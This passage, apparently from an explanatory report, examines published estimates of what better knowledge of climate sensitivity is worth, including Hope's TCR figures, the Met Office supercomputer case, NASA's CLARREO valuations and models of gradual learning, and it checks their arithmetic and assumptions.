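British policy in 2013 is an example. Otto and colleagues published a lower estimate of TCR, 1.4°C, and the Conservative peer Matt Ridley took it to mean that climate change would be slow and harmless. Hope replied that even the lower estimate supported a much tougher policy, because it implied a social cost of carbon of $80 per tonne. Britain's minimum carbon price was £16 (about $25), and only the most energy-intensive firms paid it. That price was so far below both $80 and $100 that it evidently did not depend on which figure was right. Learning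 TCR may be worth almost nothing to such a government, as with the legislature that would not allow cuts above 0.2. It would be worth a great deal if the result were alarming enough to change the politics, but PAGE09 cannot show whether that would happen.

### The $590 billion in a supercomputer's business case

An earlier calculation by Hope helped to justify the new supercomputer that the British government announced in October 2014 for the Met Office, the national weather service. The UK government's *£97 million supercomputer makes UK world leader in weather and climate science* (2014) put the expected benefits to the country at £2 billion.

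Cambridge Judge Business School's *Improving climate modelling* (2014) describes Hope's contribution to the business case. He estimated that better information about a key component of climate sensitivity was worth about $590 billion to the world. The computer would raise the chance of getting that information sooner, and the average benefit to the UK from this use alone was just under £1 billion, about ten times the cost of the machine. If the government's £2 billion total includes this benefit, the benefit makes up nearly half of it.

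A small improvement in the odds would be enough for the computer to justify such a figure. The UK produces roughly 4% of world output, so its proportional share of $590 billion is about $24 billion. At the exchange rate of the time, £1 billion was about $1.6 billion, or 7% of that share. This is only a guess at the arithmetic, but it shows how even a small contribution by one country's computer can appear to pay for itself many times over when the world has so much to gain.

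It is not clear why the 2014 figure is only about a seventeenth of the $10.3 trillion that Hope published a year later. The $590 billion may be the value of getting the information sooner rather than of having it at all. The computer's role was to bring the answer forward, and Hope's 2015 values for 2020 and 2030 differ by almost the same amount, $0.6 trillion. This explanation also fits the title of Hope's 2013 paper for the Met Office, which London Economics' *Met Office* (2024) lists among its sources and which mentions reducing uncertainty in TCR "at different times". But the business school described the $590 billion as the value of receiving the information, without mentioning an earlier date. The two calculations might instead have used different damages or discount rates. Because the value grows with the square of the damage per tonne, a social cost of carbon about four times lower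 would explain the whole gap.

British evaluators still use the 2013 calculation. Meiske, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Benefit Realisation and Evaluation of the Met Office Hadley Centre*, valued three years of the Met Office's climate research at £1.9 billion, 33 times its cost of £57.6 million. They called this figure, the median of six models after a 30% reduction for optimism, a likely lower bound.

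London Economics gives the six values as £113 million, £130 million, £237 million, £3,580 million, £3,625 million and £28,310 million. Hope's 2013 paper is the basis for the first, which covers information for updating emission targets, and the fourth, which covers information that supports measures to cut emissions. The median is the midpoint of the middle two values, £237 million and £3,580 million, so nearly all of it comes from the higher of Hope's figures. If that figure were half as large, the median would fall to about £1.0 billion and the ratio to about 18 to 1. A median normally limits the effect of one extreme estimate, but it is less reliable when the estimates fall into groups this far apart.

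### A one-third cut in uncertainty by 2030

Harding and colleagues also estimated the dollar value of partly resolving an uncertainty, in their case how well solar geoengineering works. In their extended version of DICE, the planner can cut emissions, remove carbon dioxide from the air, and reflect sunlight. Reflecting sunlight cools some regions too much and others too little, so it cannot exactly reverse the effects of greenhouse gases. They measure the mismatch as an angle between the two patterns of regional change, with 0° a perfect match, and allow five angles from 2° to 47°. Reflecting sunlight can prevent 99% of global climate damages at 2° and 45% at 47°.

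Reducing this uncertainty by a third in 2030 is worth about $4.5 trillion, roughly half the value of perfect information. The simple formula gives nearly the same share, because cutting the standard deviation by a third removes 56% of the variance. Most of the gain from perfect information comes from lower climate damages rather than cheaper policy.

Harding and colleagues conclude that reducing this uncertainty is similar in value to reducing uncertainty about ECS. They compare their estimates for perfect information. If the simple formula also holds for ECS, halving the ECS range would be worth three quarters of those estimates, or $13.5 trillion without solar geoengineering and $4.5 trillion with it. Hope's $10.3 trillion for TCR lies between them. This somewhat supports the rough size of Hope's estimate but not its exact value, because the two studies put dollar values on different quantities,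 and Harding and colleagues warn that their own figures could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

These estimates all assume that the new information is correct. Harding and colleagues also calculated what a false belief would cost if the planner never discovered the mistake. Believing that solar geoengineering works perfectly when the true angle is 45° costs about $115 trillion, and the opposite mistake costs about $95 trillion. Both are around ten times the value of perfect information. If the planner learns the truth in 2050, overconfidence costs at most $1.9 trillion. Research that narrowed the range around the wrong value could therefore do more harm than a correct narrowing does good, especially if nobody kept checking.

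The assumption of a single planner also matters. Harding and colleagues point out that better information may do harm when many governments make the decisions instead. Greater confidence in solar geoengineering could weaken the incentive to negotiate, or encourage one country to deploy it alone and provoke a conflict.

Harding and colleagues put the cost of a large research programme on solar geoengineering at about $2 billion, and estimate that the benefit would be around a thousand times larger even if the programme reduced uncertainty by only a fifth. Like Hope, they assume the reduction, so the ratio is little evidence that $2 billion would achieve it. Cooke et al. (2015) instead start from a particular satellite system and how much sooner it could establish the rate of warming.

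## Valuing a satellite system by how early it would detect fast warming

CLARREO, the Climate Absolute Radiance and Refractivity Observatory, is a proposed set of space instruments that would measure the radiation leaving the Earth much more accurately than existing satellites do. Scientists would also use its readings to correct those of other satellites. Bruce Wielicki, a NASA climate scientist, explained in a 2019 article that weather instruments typically measure temperature to within 0.3°C, which is good enough for a forecast. But the planet warms by only about that much in a decade, so climate scientists want an accuracy of 0.03°C.

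Roger Cooke of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, worked with Wielicki and other NASA scientists to put a price on that accuracy. In *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (2013), they estimated how much sooner better instruments would let us know the rate of warming with confidence, and what knowing it sooner would be worth. Hope assumed a date for the new knowledge, whereas Cooke and colleagues calculated it from the accuracy of the instruments. The date also depends on how fast the climate warms, because a fast trend stands out from the noise sooner than a slow one.

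### Why a more accurate instrument needs fewer years

Suppose scientists measure some feature of the climate for Δt years and fit a straight line to find its trend. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, use this formula for the error in the trend:

σ² = 12(Δt)⁻³(σ²var τvar + σ²cal τcal + σ²orbit τorbit).

Here σ is the standard error of the trend per year. The bracket adds up three sources of error, each with a variance (σ²) and a time in years (τ) over which an error typically persists:

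- σ²var and τvar describe natural variability, such as the swings between El Niño and La Niña. No instrument can remove it.
- σ²cal and τcal describe calibration errors, which arise when an instrument drifts or when its replacement reads slightly differently. They persist for roughly the lifetime of an instrument.
- σ²orbit and τorbit describe sampling errors, which arise because a satellite passes over each place only at certain times.

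The formula follows from fitting a line to N independent measurements, evenly spaced in time and each with variance s². The variance of the slope is s² divided by the sum of the measurements' squared distances from the record's midpoint. The average squared distance is (Δt)²/12, so the variance is 12s²/(N(Δt)²). If errors persist for τ years, the record contains only about Δt/τ independent measurements. Substituting this for N gives 12s²τ/(Δt)³, which is one term of the formula.

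The standard error is the square root of this, so it falls with the 3/2 power of time. A longer record spreads the measurements over a longer span, which reduces the error in proportion to Δt, and contains more independent measurements, which reduces it in proportion to the square root of Δt. Doubling the length of the record therefore divides the error by about 2.8.

Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*, a working paper, give numbers for one quantity, the sunlight that clouds reflect back to space. They compare CERES, NASA's existing instruments for measuring the Earth's energy balance, with CERES corrected by CLARREO. Natural variability has a standard deviation of 0.6% and persists for 0.8 years, so it contributes 0.6² × 0.8 = 0.29 to the bracket. Calibration errors persist for 10 years in both systems, but their standard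 deviation is 1% for CERES alone and 0.15% with CLARREO. They contribute 10 to the bracket in the first case and 0.23 in the second. Sampling errors are small in both. The resulting standard errors, in percentage points per decade, are:

| Observing system | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERES alone | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| CERES corrected by CLARREO | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
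| Perfect instruments | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The bracketed term is about 18 times as large for CERES alone as for the corrected system. Because the error depends on the cube of time, CERES alone needs about 2.6 times as many years (the cube root of 18) to reach the same precision. CLARREO needs only about 25% more years than perfect instruments would, so improving its accuracy further would save very little time.

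### From a confident trend to a new emissions path

The next step is to say what the world would do with the knowledge. Cooke and colleagues assume a trigger, a measured value which sets off a change of policy once scientists are sufficiently confident that the climate has exceeded it. In the main case the trigger is a warming rate of 0.2°C per decade, with 95% confidence. The world switches policy when

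observed rate > 0.2 + 1.65 × 10σ.

The factor of 10 converts a yearly error to a decadal one, and a measured rate 1.65 standard errors above the trigger gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above it too. At an ECS of 3°C, DICE projects warming of about 0.28°C per decade between 2025 and 2035 if emissions continue unchecked. That is 0.08°C per decade above the trigger, so the standard error must fall below about 0.05°C per decade before the switch can happen.

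Until then the world stays on a business-as-usual path, and this assumption is a major reason the value of early detection is large. Afterwards the world moves to one of three lower-emissions paths, all from Nordhaus's work with DICE. The first is the optimal path in DICE when ECS is 3°C, and the second limits warming to 2.5°C if ECS is 3°C. The third has the steepest cuts and represents those recommended in Stern's review. The warming figures below are for an ECS of 3°C and a world that follows each path from the start.

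| Emissions path | Emissions in 2045 (billion tonnes of carbon) | Warming by 2105 |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 16.7 | 3.7°C |
| DICE optimal | 11.2 | 2.7°C |
| 2.5°C limit | 10.7 | 2.5°C |
| Stern | 4.2 | 1.7°C |

The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Draw a value of ECS at random from a probability distribution.
2. Use DICE to project the warming for that ECS under business as usual. Find the year in which CLARREO would pull the trigger, and the year in which existing satellites would.
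3. For each of those two years, switch to a lower path and calculate the present value of the benefit. The 2013 study counts only the damages averted, while the later ones subtract the cost of cutting emissions.
4. Subtract the benefit of switching in the later year from the benefit of switching in the earlier one.
5. Repeat for many draws (924 in the 2016 article) and average the results.

The distribution in step 1 comes from a 2007 paper by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, and the US government working group on the social cost of carbon had adopted it. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks raise this to ECS = 1.2/(1 − f), where f follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The mean gives an ECS of 3.2°C, and values one standard deviation below and above it give 2.1°C and 6.3°C. The distribution of ECS therefore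 has a long tail of high values, which the working group cut off at 10°C.

This tail now looks too heavy. The truncated distribution puts about 16% of the probability above 5°C, whereas the IPCC's 2021 assessment puts at most 10% outside the range of 2 to 5°C. Early detection is worth most when ECS is high, so a newer distribution would probably lower the estimates.

The trigger date also narrows the range of possible ECS values. In the 2016 article, if CLARREO triggers in 2040, ECS must lie between 3.4 and 4.7°C, because a higher ECS would have triggered it earlier and a lower one would not have triggered it yet. Existing satellites would trigger in 2040 only if ECS were between 8.5 and 10°C, in which case CLARREO would have triggered in 2035. If ECS is below 2.0°C, neither system triggers within the period of the analysis. Since the date gives only a range for ECS, the planner must choose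 the path that does best on average over that range.

In DICE, the emissions path and ECS together determine the rate of warming, so a planner who knows the rate can work out ECS. In reality, aerosols have offset an uncertain share of the warming, which makes ECS harder to infer. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that some other observation or method would greatly reduce the uncertainty about aerosols by 2020. Part of the value they calculate therefore depends on a scientific advance that CLARREO would not provide.

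When the switch is triggered, emissions also fall at once to the new path's level for that year. A switch to the Stern path in 2045 would cut them by 75%, from 16.7 to 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon, which no economy could do overnight. The world does not make up for the extra carbon it emitted before the switch, so a late switch to the 2.5°C path does not keep warming below 2.5°C.

### Averted damages, then net benefits

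Cooke and colleagues have published three rounds of results. The figures show how much more the world gains from CLARREO than from existing satellites, as a present value in trillions of 2008 dollars.

| Round | Discount rate 2.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: averted damages only; temperature trigger; switch to the DICE path | 17.6 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| 2016 article: net of abatement costs; temperature trigger; choice of path | 16.7 | 9.0 | 1.07 |
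| 2016 working paper: net of abatement costs; cloud trigger; choice of path | 38.8 | 19.9 | 2.0 |

The first row follows the US government's method for the social cost of carbon, which counts only damages. This makes any cut in emissions look beneficial, however expensive it is. Replacing the DICE path with the Stern path raised the 2013 value at 5% to $5.0 trillion.

The 2016 article subtracts abatement costs, which makes the same early switch to the Stern path worth minus $1.2 trillion at a 5% discount rate. At that rate, the Stern path costs more than it saves, because the world pays for the cuts decades before it avoids most of the damage. Switching when CLARREO triggers loses $1.56 trillion compared with business as usual. That is about $1.2 trillion more than the $0.35 trillion lost by switching when existing satellites trigger, because the world starts the loss-making policy sooner.

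Earlier knowledge can do harm here because the government must move to the Stern path when the trigger comes and cannot ignore what it has learned. Cooke and colleagues therefore let the government choose among the paths at that point, taking into account what the trigger's date implies about ECS. They call the result a real option value, the value of being able to choose a policy after learning more.

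An early trigger means ECS is high, and the Stern path is then usually best. The 2.5°C path does best after triggers at intermediate dates, and the DICE path after late ones. Cooke and colleagues argue that the advice economists often give, to make modest cuts now and larger ones later, holds only if ECS is low or moderate. If a good observing system shows early that ECS is high, steep cuts should start at once.

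Choosing the path after the trigger, rather than fixing one in advance, adds only about 8% to the value at all three discount rates. At 3%, for example, the best single path to use for every trigger date is the 2.5°C limit, which gives $8.3 trillion, and choosing after the trigger raises this to $9.0 trillion. At the two lower rates, the Stern path has a strong advantage only when ECS is above 6°C, which has a probability of about 10% in the distribution. A planner with more than three lower paths to choose from would presumably gain more.

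The 2013 figures are probably too high even as estimates of averted damages. In the 2016 article's table of yearly damages for an ECS of 3°C, damage on the Stern path is zero from 2095 onwards, although the world is still about 1.7°C warmer than before industrialisation. Under business as usual, 1.8°C of warming in 2045 costs $2.3 trillion a year. On the DICE path, yearly damage falls from $3.1 trillion in 2085 to $0.6 trillion in 2115 while the temperature keeps rising. The listed damages appear to shrink with emissions, when they should depend on temperature. If damage grows with the square of warming, damage on the DICE path in 2105 would be about $15 trillion, compared with $1.9 trillion in the table.

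The 2013 totals appear to share this problem. At 3%, switching to the DICE path when CLARREO triggers reduces the average present value of damages from $209 trillion to $54 trillion, averting $156 trillion. In the 2016 article, the same switch has a net benefit of $32 trillion, and Cooke and colleagues put the abatement cost of the DICE path at about $20 trillion, so the switch averts only about $52 trillion in damages. Abatement costs cannot explain that gap. It seems that the damage calculation changed between the two studies and that the 2016 results are more credible. In those results, CLARREO is worth $5.9 trillion for the DICE path alone, about half the 2013 figure of $11.7 trillion.

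### A trigger based on clouds

Temperature is an indirect guide to climate sensitivity, and clouds are the main reason for the uncertainty. The Cooke and colleagues working paper therefore replaces the warming rate with the change in the sunlight that clouds reflect. It holds every other feedback at the average of the climate models and attributes all the uncertainty about ECS to this one. If a doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre, each degree of warming then changes the sunlight that clouds let in by

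1.55 − 3.7/ECS watts per square metre.

At an ECS of 3°C this is +0.32, meaning clouds reflect less sunlight as the planet warms, which adds to the warming. At an ECS of 2°C it is −0.30, meaning clouds reflect more and counteract the warming. Clouds reflect about 50 watts per square metre, so with an ECS of 3°C and warming of 0.3°C per decade, the sunlight they reflect would fall by about 0.2% per decade.

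The world switches policy once scientists are 95% sure that clouds are not becoming more reflective by more than 0.1% per decade, which roughly corresponds to an ECS above 2°C. This trigger is written as a trend of −0.1% per decade because a positive trend means that clouds are reflecting less.

With an ECS of about 4.5°C and warming of 0.35°C per decade, the true trend would be +0.5% per decade. This is 0.6 points above the trigger, so the standard error must fall to 0.6/1.65, or 0.36 points. By the formula, that takes 17 years with CLARREO and 45 years with CERES alone. This rough calculation agrees with the working paper's DICE results, in which a CLARREO trigger in 2040 implies an ECS between 4.0 and 5.9°C, and CERES alone would trigger between 2070 and 2080. Triggers in 2035 and 2040 account for 45% of the $19.9 trillion at the 3% discount rate.

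The cloud trigger is worth about twice as much as the temperature trigger, even though temperature generally triggers earlier. The cloud figure is higher because existing satellites measure cloud trends so poorly that CLARREO's lead over them is longer. A sensible government would watch both signals and act on whichever became clear first. If the temperature record had already prompted action, later confirmation from clouds would add little. The $19.9 trillion for clouds therefore probably overstates what better cloud measurements would add in practice, and it would be wrong to add it to the $9.0 trillion for temperature.

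Part of the difference also comes from an assumption about how often operators replace their instruments. *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2020), the journal version, explains that calibration errors last 10 years in the cloud calculation but only 5 in the temperature one, because weather agencies replace their instruments more often. Cooke, Golub and colleagues expect that the figure would be 5 years for both in a purpose-built climate observing system. In the example above, the wait would then fall to 16 years with CLARREO and 36 years with CERES alone, so CLARREO's lead would shrink from 28 years to about 20. The journal version still concludes that better cloud measurements would be worth more than better temperature measurements.

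The assumption that clouds alone explain differences in ECS may also matter. The working paper questions whether it is plausible to attribute an ECS of 10°C entirely to low clouds. If other feedbacks are uncertain too, a given cloud trend is weaker evidence about ECS, and a planner who relied on it could choose the wrong path.

### Why demanding more confidence can raise the value

One might expect information to be worth less to a government that demands more proof before it acts. In these studies the opposite is usually true. When the 2013 study raised the required confidence from 95% to 97.5%, the value at a 3% discount rate rose from $11.7 trillion to $14.2 trillion. In the cloud study, raising the requirement from 1.65 to 2.3 standard errors increased the value from $19.9 trillion to $22.8 trillion. (The working paper labels 2.3 standard errors as 97.5% confidence, but it is closer to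 99%.)

The trend-error formula explains this, because the time needed to detect a steady trend grows with the 2/3 power of the number of standard errors required. Going from 1.65 to 2.3 therefore multiplies both waiting times by about 1.25. In the example with a 0.5% cloud trend, the wait becomes 21 years with CLARREO and 57 years with CERES alone, and CLARREO's lead grows from 28 years to 35.

The stricter requirement makes both systems trigger later, so the world spends more years on business as usual with either one. The value goes up only because it measures the difference between the two systems, and the extra delay does more harm with the slower one. A large value can therefore reflect poor outcomes without the new instruments as much as good outcomes with them.

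The effect reverses when the trigger is very high. If the government waits for a cloud trend above 1% per decade, the value at 3% falls from $2.0 trillion to $1.5 trillion as the requirement rises from 1.65 to 2.3 standard errors. At the stricter level, CERES alone never triggers the switch, and CLARREO triggers it only if ECS is above 7.7°C, too late for the switch to bring much benefit.

The working paper reports 28 variations on its main case. At 1.65 standard errors and a 3% discount rate, some of the results are:

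| Change from the main case | Value (trillions of 2008 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Main case: trigger of −0.1% per decade, launch in 2020 | 19.9 |
| Trigger of 0.3% | 15.5 |
| Trigger of 0.5% | 11.5 |
| Trigger of 1% | 2.0 |
| Launch in 2025 | 17.0 |
| Launch in 2030 | 14.2 |
| Launch in 2040 | 8.3 |

The discount rate affects the estimated value most, and the required confidence affects it least. Cooke and colleagues doubt that society would wait for a cloud trend above 0.2%, given the damage that business as usual would cause at an ECS of more than about 2.5°C. They compare the decision rule to a thought experiment in physics, which helps to value information but does not predict what governments will do. The sensitivity tests have the same limitation, because they vary the details of the trigger but all assume that the world changes course as soon as it is reached.

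### What the observing system would cost

Wielicki put worldwide spending on climate research at about $4 billion a year. He estimated that a rigorous observing system, with the analysis and modelling needed to use it, might triple that, adding $8 billion a year for at least 30 years. *Climate Change Accuracy*, a set of conference slides by Wielicki, Cooke and colleagues (2015), rounds the extra cost up to $10 billion a year and puts its present value over 30 years at $200 billion to $250 billion. Dividing the 2013 value of $11.7 trillion by that present value gives a return of about $50 per dollar.

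The return is lower with the 2016 results, which subtract abatement costs. At a 3% discount rate, the $9.0 trillion benefit implies a return of $36 to $45 per dollar spent. At 5%, spending $10 billion a year for 30 years has a present value of about $154 billion, so the $1.07 trillion benefit implies about $7 per dollar. Even the lower return would make the system a very good investment if it works and governments respond as the model assumes.

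The 2013 study also found that postponing the launch from 2020 to 2030 would lower the system's value at a 3% discount rate from $11.7 trillion to $9.2 trillion, or by about $250 billion for each year of delay. This is about 30 times the system's extra cost of $8 billion a year, and about four times Hope's figure of $60 billion for each year of delay in narrowing TCR. The NASA figures are inconsistent: the 2015 slides give $650 billion a year, and Wielicki's 2019 article gives about $500 billion. The cloud study may account for some of the increase, since its results for launches in 2020 and 2025 imply a loss of about $580 billion a year. The $250 billion figure has the clearest derivation, but it relies on the 2013 study's doubtful damage figures.

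The working paper attributes these returns to a complete advanced observing system, which does not yet exist, rather than to CLARREO alone, because governments would base their decisions on many kinds of observation. The cost estimate therefore covers a worldwide system, but the benefit estimate still uses the timing of a single measurement. If governments wanted several kinds of evidence to agree before they acted, they would have to wait for the slowest, and the head start could be shorter than the calculation assumes. Wielicki notes that scientists track about 50 essential climate variables, and that most of them have at most two independent observing systems.

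The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Four of the 2016 article's six authors worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and NASA funded the work on the cloud trigger. This is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the calculation, especially the damage figures. It does not make the results wrong, and others can check them using the published detail.

### Where CLARREO stands in 2026

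The estimates assume that accurate measurements begin in 2020 and that a new instrument is launched every five years. So far NASA has built only CLARREO Pathfinder, a single instrument to demonstrate the technology. NASA now uses the "C" in CLARREO to mean "Calibration" instead of "Climate". The instrument launched to the International Space Station on 15 May 2026, and NASA installed it on the outside of the station on 22 May (NASA, *CLARREO Pathfinder*, 2026). A queue of commercial launches on the same type of rocket had delayed it, according to the Technical University of Denmark (DTU, 2026), which supplied technology for the mission.

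In July 2026 NASA announced the instrument's first measurements, a five-minute strip of ocean, land and clouds over western Canada. The instrument was then in the first phase of commissioning, with several more months of tests to come. By the working paper's figures, starting a full system six years late reduces its value from $19.9 trillion to about $16.4 trillion at a 3% discount rate.

Pathfinder measures only reflected sunlight, so it is relevant to the cloud trigger but not directly to the temperature trigger. NASA gives Pathfinder's uncertainty as 0.3 to 0.6%, well below that of existing sensors but two to four times the 0.15% that the cloud study assumes for CLARREO. If that uncertainty carried over unchanged to the cloud trend, a series of such instruments would need 22 to 33 years to detect the 0.5% trend in the earlier example. Instruments with the full CLARREO accuracy would need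 17 years, and CERES alone would need 45.

Pathfinder cannot establish such a trend by itself. Even at the full CLARREO accuracy, ten years of data leave a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points per decade, four times the 0.2% trend the model implies for an ECS of 3°C. Pathfinder's measurements could still help later missions. As NASA points out, highly accurate calibration makes a long record less vulnerable to gaps between instruments, so a successor could extend the record even if it launched after Pathfinder stopped working.

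## Models in which knowledge accumulates gradually

In the NASA calculation, the world changes policy only once, when the evidence reaches the trigger. A more sensible planner would adjust policy each time the evidence shifted. Estimating the dollar value of that kind of learning requires a different method, because the best policy for this decade depends on what the planner expects to learn in later decades.

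### Planning for news that keeps arriving

If the planner learns something new every decade, they need a policy for each state of partial knowledge, not only for before and after a single discovery. Suppose each decade's evidence makes ECS look higher than expected, lower, or about the same. After ten decades there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories. The planner has to choose a policy for the 2030s that does well on average across all the histories that could follow it.

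Economists keep this manageable either by allowing only a few histories or by compressing everything the planner has learned into two numbers, a best estimate m and a variance v. With those two numbers they can solve the problem one period at a time. If K is capital, M the carbon in the air and T the temperature, then

V(K, M, T, m, v) = max over policies of { U + β × E[V(K′, M′, T′, m′, v′)] }.

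V is the highest welfare the planner can still achieve, U is welfare in the current period, β scales down later welfare, and the primes mark next period's values. m′ depends on next period's temperature, which the planner does not yet know, so E averages over the possible temperatures. V on the right-hand side includes the best response to all later observations, so the planner anticipates learning in every period.

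### A narrowing range under a 2°C limit

Mori and Shiogama allowed only a few histories, but they took the pace of learning from climate science. In earlier work, Shiogama and colleagues had treated each of 14 climate models as if it were the real world and checked how well its temperatures up to a given year predicted its warming in the 2090s. Mori and Shiogama updated this test and found that observations up to 2039 remove more than 60% of the uncertainty about warming in the 2090s, and observations up to 2089 remove about 80%.

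Mori and Shiogama then turned to MARIA, an integrated assessment model with detailed energy technologies and land use. ECS can take eight equally likely values, from 2.3 to 4.7°C. The planner narrows these to three neighbouring values by 2040 and two by 2050, and learns the true value only after 2100. The ranges can overlap, so if the third-lowest value is true, the planner in 2040 might be considering the lowest three values, the second to fourth, or the third to fifth. This produces 24 possible learning histories. Even split into six parts, the problem took six desktop computers about three months to solve.

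The planner must also keep warming below a fixed limit. The table shows, in trillions of 2005 dollars, the world's total output from 2000 to 2100 for a planner who never learns, and how much learning adds.

| Limit on warming | Output without learning | Added by gradual learning | Added by full information from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 14,473 | 109 | 116 |
| 2°C | 13,635 | 298 | 528 |

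Under the looser limit, gradual learning gives 93% of the benefit of knowing everything at once. Under the stricter limit it gives only 56%, probably because a planner aiming for 2°C has to make most of the expensive decisions before 2040, while the range of possible climate sensitivity is still wide.

These are by far the largest estimates described so far, partly because Mori and Shiogama did not discount them. They doubted that present value is the right measure for research whose results appear many years later. Most of the gain from gradual learning comes after 2050. If the gain were spread evenly over the years from 2050 to 2100, a 3% discount rate would reduce the $298 trillion to a present value of about $47 trillion in 2010.

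The other reason is the limit itself, which Mori and Shiogama relaxed to 2.5°C for the two highest values of ECS, 4.1 and 4.7°C, because no path in the model stayed below 2°C in those cases. The most expensive case is therefore an ECS of 3.7°C, the highest value to which the 2°C limit still applies. A planner who never learns the ECS has to follow a path strict enough for that case, whatever the true value is. If ECS is low, warming reaches only about 1.85°C by 2100, and the planner has cut emissions more than the limit required. Most of the value of learning comes from avoiding these unnecessary cuts. If Mori and Shiogama had relaxed the limit for an ECS of 3.7°C as well, the uninformed planner could have cut less, and learning would probably have been worth less.

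The planner in MARIA holds emissions to around 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, about half their level in 2000, until better knowledge arrives. The world now emits more than three times what the planner allows. Real governments have not made the cuts that a low ECS would let them undo, so they cannot gain most of the $298 trillion. Learning about ECS could still be valuable to them, but mainly if it proved to be high and they acted on that knowledge.

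A temperature limit raises the value of information in other models too. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes report in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy* that Keller and colleagues valued information about ECS at about $10 billion without a temperature limit and $800 billion with a limit of 2.5°C.

### Weighing the risk of overshoot against cost

*Value of Information under Climate Targets* (Neubersch, 2014) explains that limits can also make information look harmful. Governments often state their goal as a probability, such as a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is a two-thirds chance and that ECS has three equally likely values, for which staying below 2°C would cost $1 trillion, $2 trillion and $9 trillion. A planner who does not know the true value spends $2 trillion, which is enough in two cases out of three. A planner who learns the true value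 knows whether a given amount of spending will succeed, so the chance of success is either zero or 100%, and only 100% meets the goal. Meeting the goal in all three cases costs $4 trillion on average, so the information appears to be worth minus $2 trillion.

Information can have a negative value here because a planner who learns that ECS is high must abandon the old policy to meet the goal. Normally the planner could keep that policy, so information could not have a negative value. The calculation also does not count the warming that the extra $7 trillion prevents as a benefit.

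Neubersch's remedy, cost-risk analysis, replaces the fixed limit with a penalty:

1. For each possible ECS, count the degree-years above 2°C. One degree-year is one degree of excess warming for one year.
2. Subtract these from welfare, multiplied by a weight. Choose the weight so that a planner who never learns ends up with exactly a 66% chance of staying below 2°C.
3. Keep the weight fixed, let the planner learn, and measure the gain.

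The weight stands in for a damage function. It expresses how bad people must think overshooting is if they consider the 66% goal worth its cost. Neubersch first tried penalising the probability of overshooting instead of the size of the overshoot. Under that penalty, a planner who learned that ECS was in the top tenth of its range stopped cutting emissions altogether, because missing the limit by a lot carried the same penalty as missing it by a little.

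Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Supplement to Operationalizing Climate Targets under Learning*, put the value of learning ECS in 2015 instead of 2075 at 0.66% of world consumption each year, or about $355 billion a year at 2012 levels. For a 3°C limit, the value falls below $53 billion a year. The planner still learns everything on one date, but the later date represents learning only from observed temperatures, without extra research, so the estimate compares a breakthrough with gradual learning.

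Neubersch and colleagues argue that their results are of the same order of magnitude as those of Nordhaus and Popp, who found that learning about the climate's response in 2015 instead of 2045 was worth $7.8 billion. This overstates the agreement, because the $7.8 billion is a single present value, while the $53 billion recurs every year. Spread over 30 years, the $7.8 billion averages $260 million for each year sooner, which is consistent with the modest share for ECS in Nordhaus and Popp's total. A yearly gain of $355 billion that grows with consumption at about 2.2% a year has a present value of around $11 trillion at the model's discount rate of about 5.4%. That is close to Hope's $10.3 trillion, but the two methods have so little in common that the match may be a coincidence.

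Delay matters much more here than in Hope's or Khabbazan's results. Neubersch found that the value of learning halves before 2030. About two thirds of that value comes from the economy before 2050, when a planner who has learned that ECS is low can burn fossil fuels for longer. *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* also finds that meeting a temperature limit costs more the later people learn how much more carbon they can emit. Under a strict limit, most of the decisions that knowledge could improve are made in the next few decades.

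A planner who knows in advance when the answer will arrive can prepare for it, but this preparation accounts for only about 3% of the total value. The size of the stakes and the date of the answer matter far more.

Ambrosi (2006), in *Attention au rythme du changement climatique !*, used a model called RESPONSE_Θ to find the cheapest way to keep total warming below 2°C and the speed of warming below 0.3°C per decade. The later the planner learns ECS, the deeper the early cuts have to be. But for near-term decisions, knowing the right limit on the speed of warming mattered more than knowing either ECS or the right limit on total warming. This is probably because a speed limit restricts emissions immediately, while a limit on total warming leaves some time. An earlier study of how fast trees can migrate had recommended a maximum of 0.1°C per decade, a third of Ambrosi's central figure. Measuring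 ECS can't settle which limit is right, because that depends on how quickly ecosystems and societies can adapt. Ambrosi therefore recommends more research on the risks of rapid warming. In several earlier models, too, information about damages was worth more than information about ECS.

### Updating beliefs from noisy temperatures

Bayesian models have no timetable for learning, because the planner's odds on ECS shift with each year's temperature. In Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, the planner starts with a best estimate of 3°C and a variance v around it. The variance then changes according to

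1/v′ = 1/v + χ²/σ².

Here χ is how much one more degree of ECS would change this year's temperature, and σ² is the variance of the random weather that obscures this effect. As carbon dioxide accumulates, χ grows, so the planner learns faster. For example, if v starts at 3, the largest variance that Jensen and Traeger consider, and χ stays at 0.02°C and σ at 0.1°C, then each year adds 0.04 to 1/v. Over 25 years, 1/v rises from 0.33 to 1.33, and the standard deviation halves from 1.7 to 0.87°C. The best estimate also moves towards the value of ECS that the new temperatures imply.

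Compared with a planner who treats 3°C as certain, this planner sets a carbon tax about 25% higher and allows about 15% less emissions. Jensen and Traeger varied the size of the random weather fluctuations to find out how much of this was due to learning. Even when the fluctuations were so large that the planner learned almost nothing, the best policy today hardly changed. In *Pricing an Unknown Climate* (Jensen and Traeger 2022), the planner also distrusts the odds, and this too makes little difference along the best path.

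These results weaken the case for delaying emissions cuts until scientists know more. A discovery can still be very valuable, even if the prospect of it has no effect on policy today, because the planner can use it in later decades.

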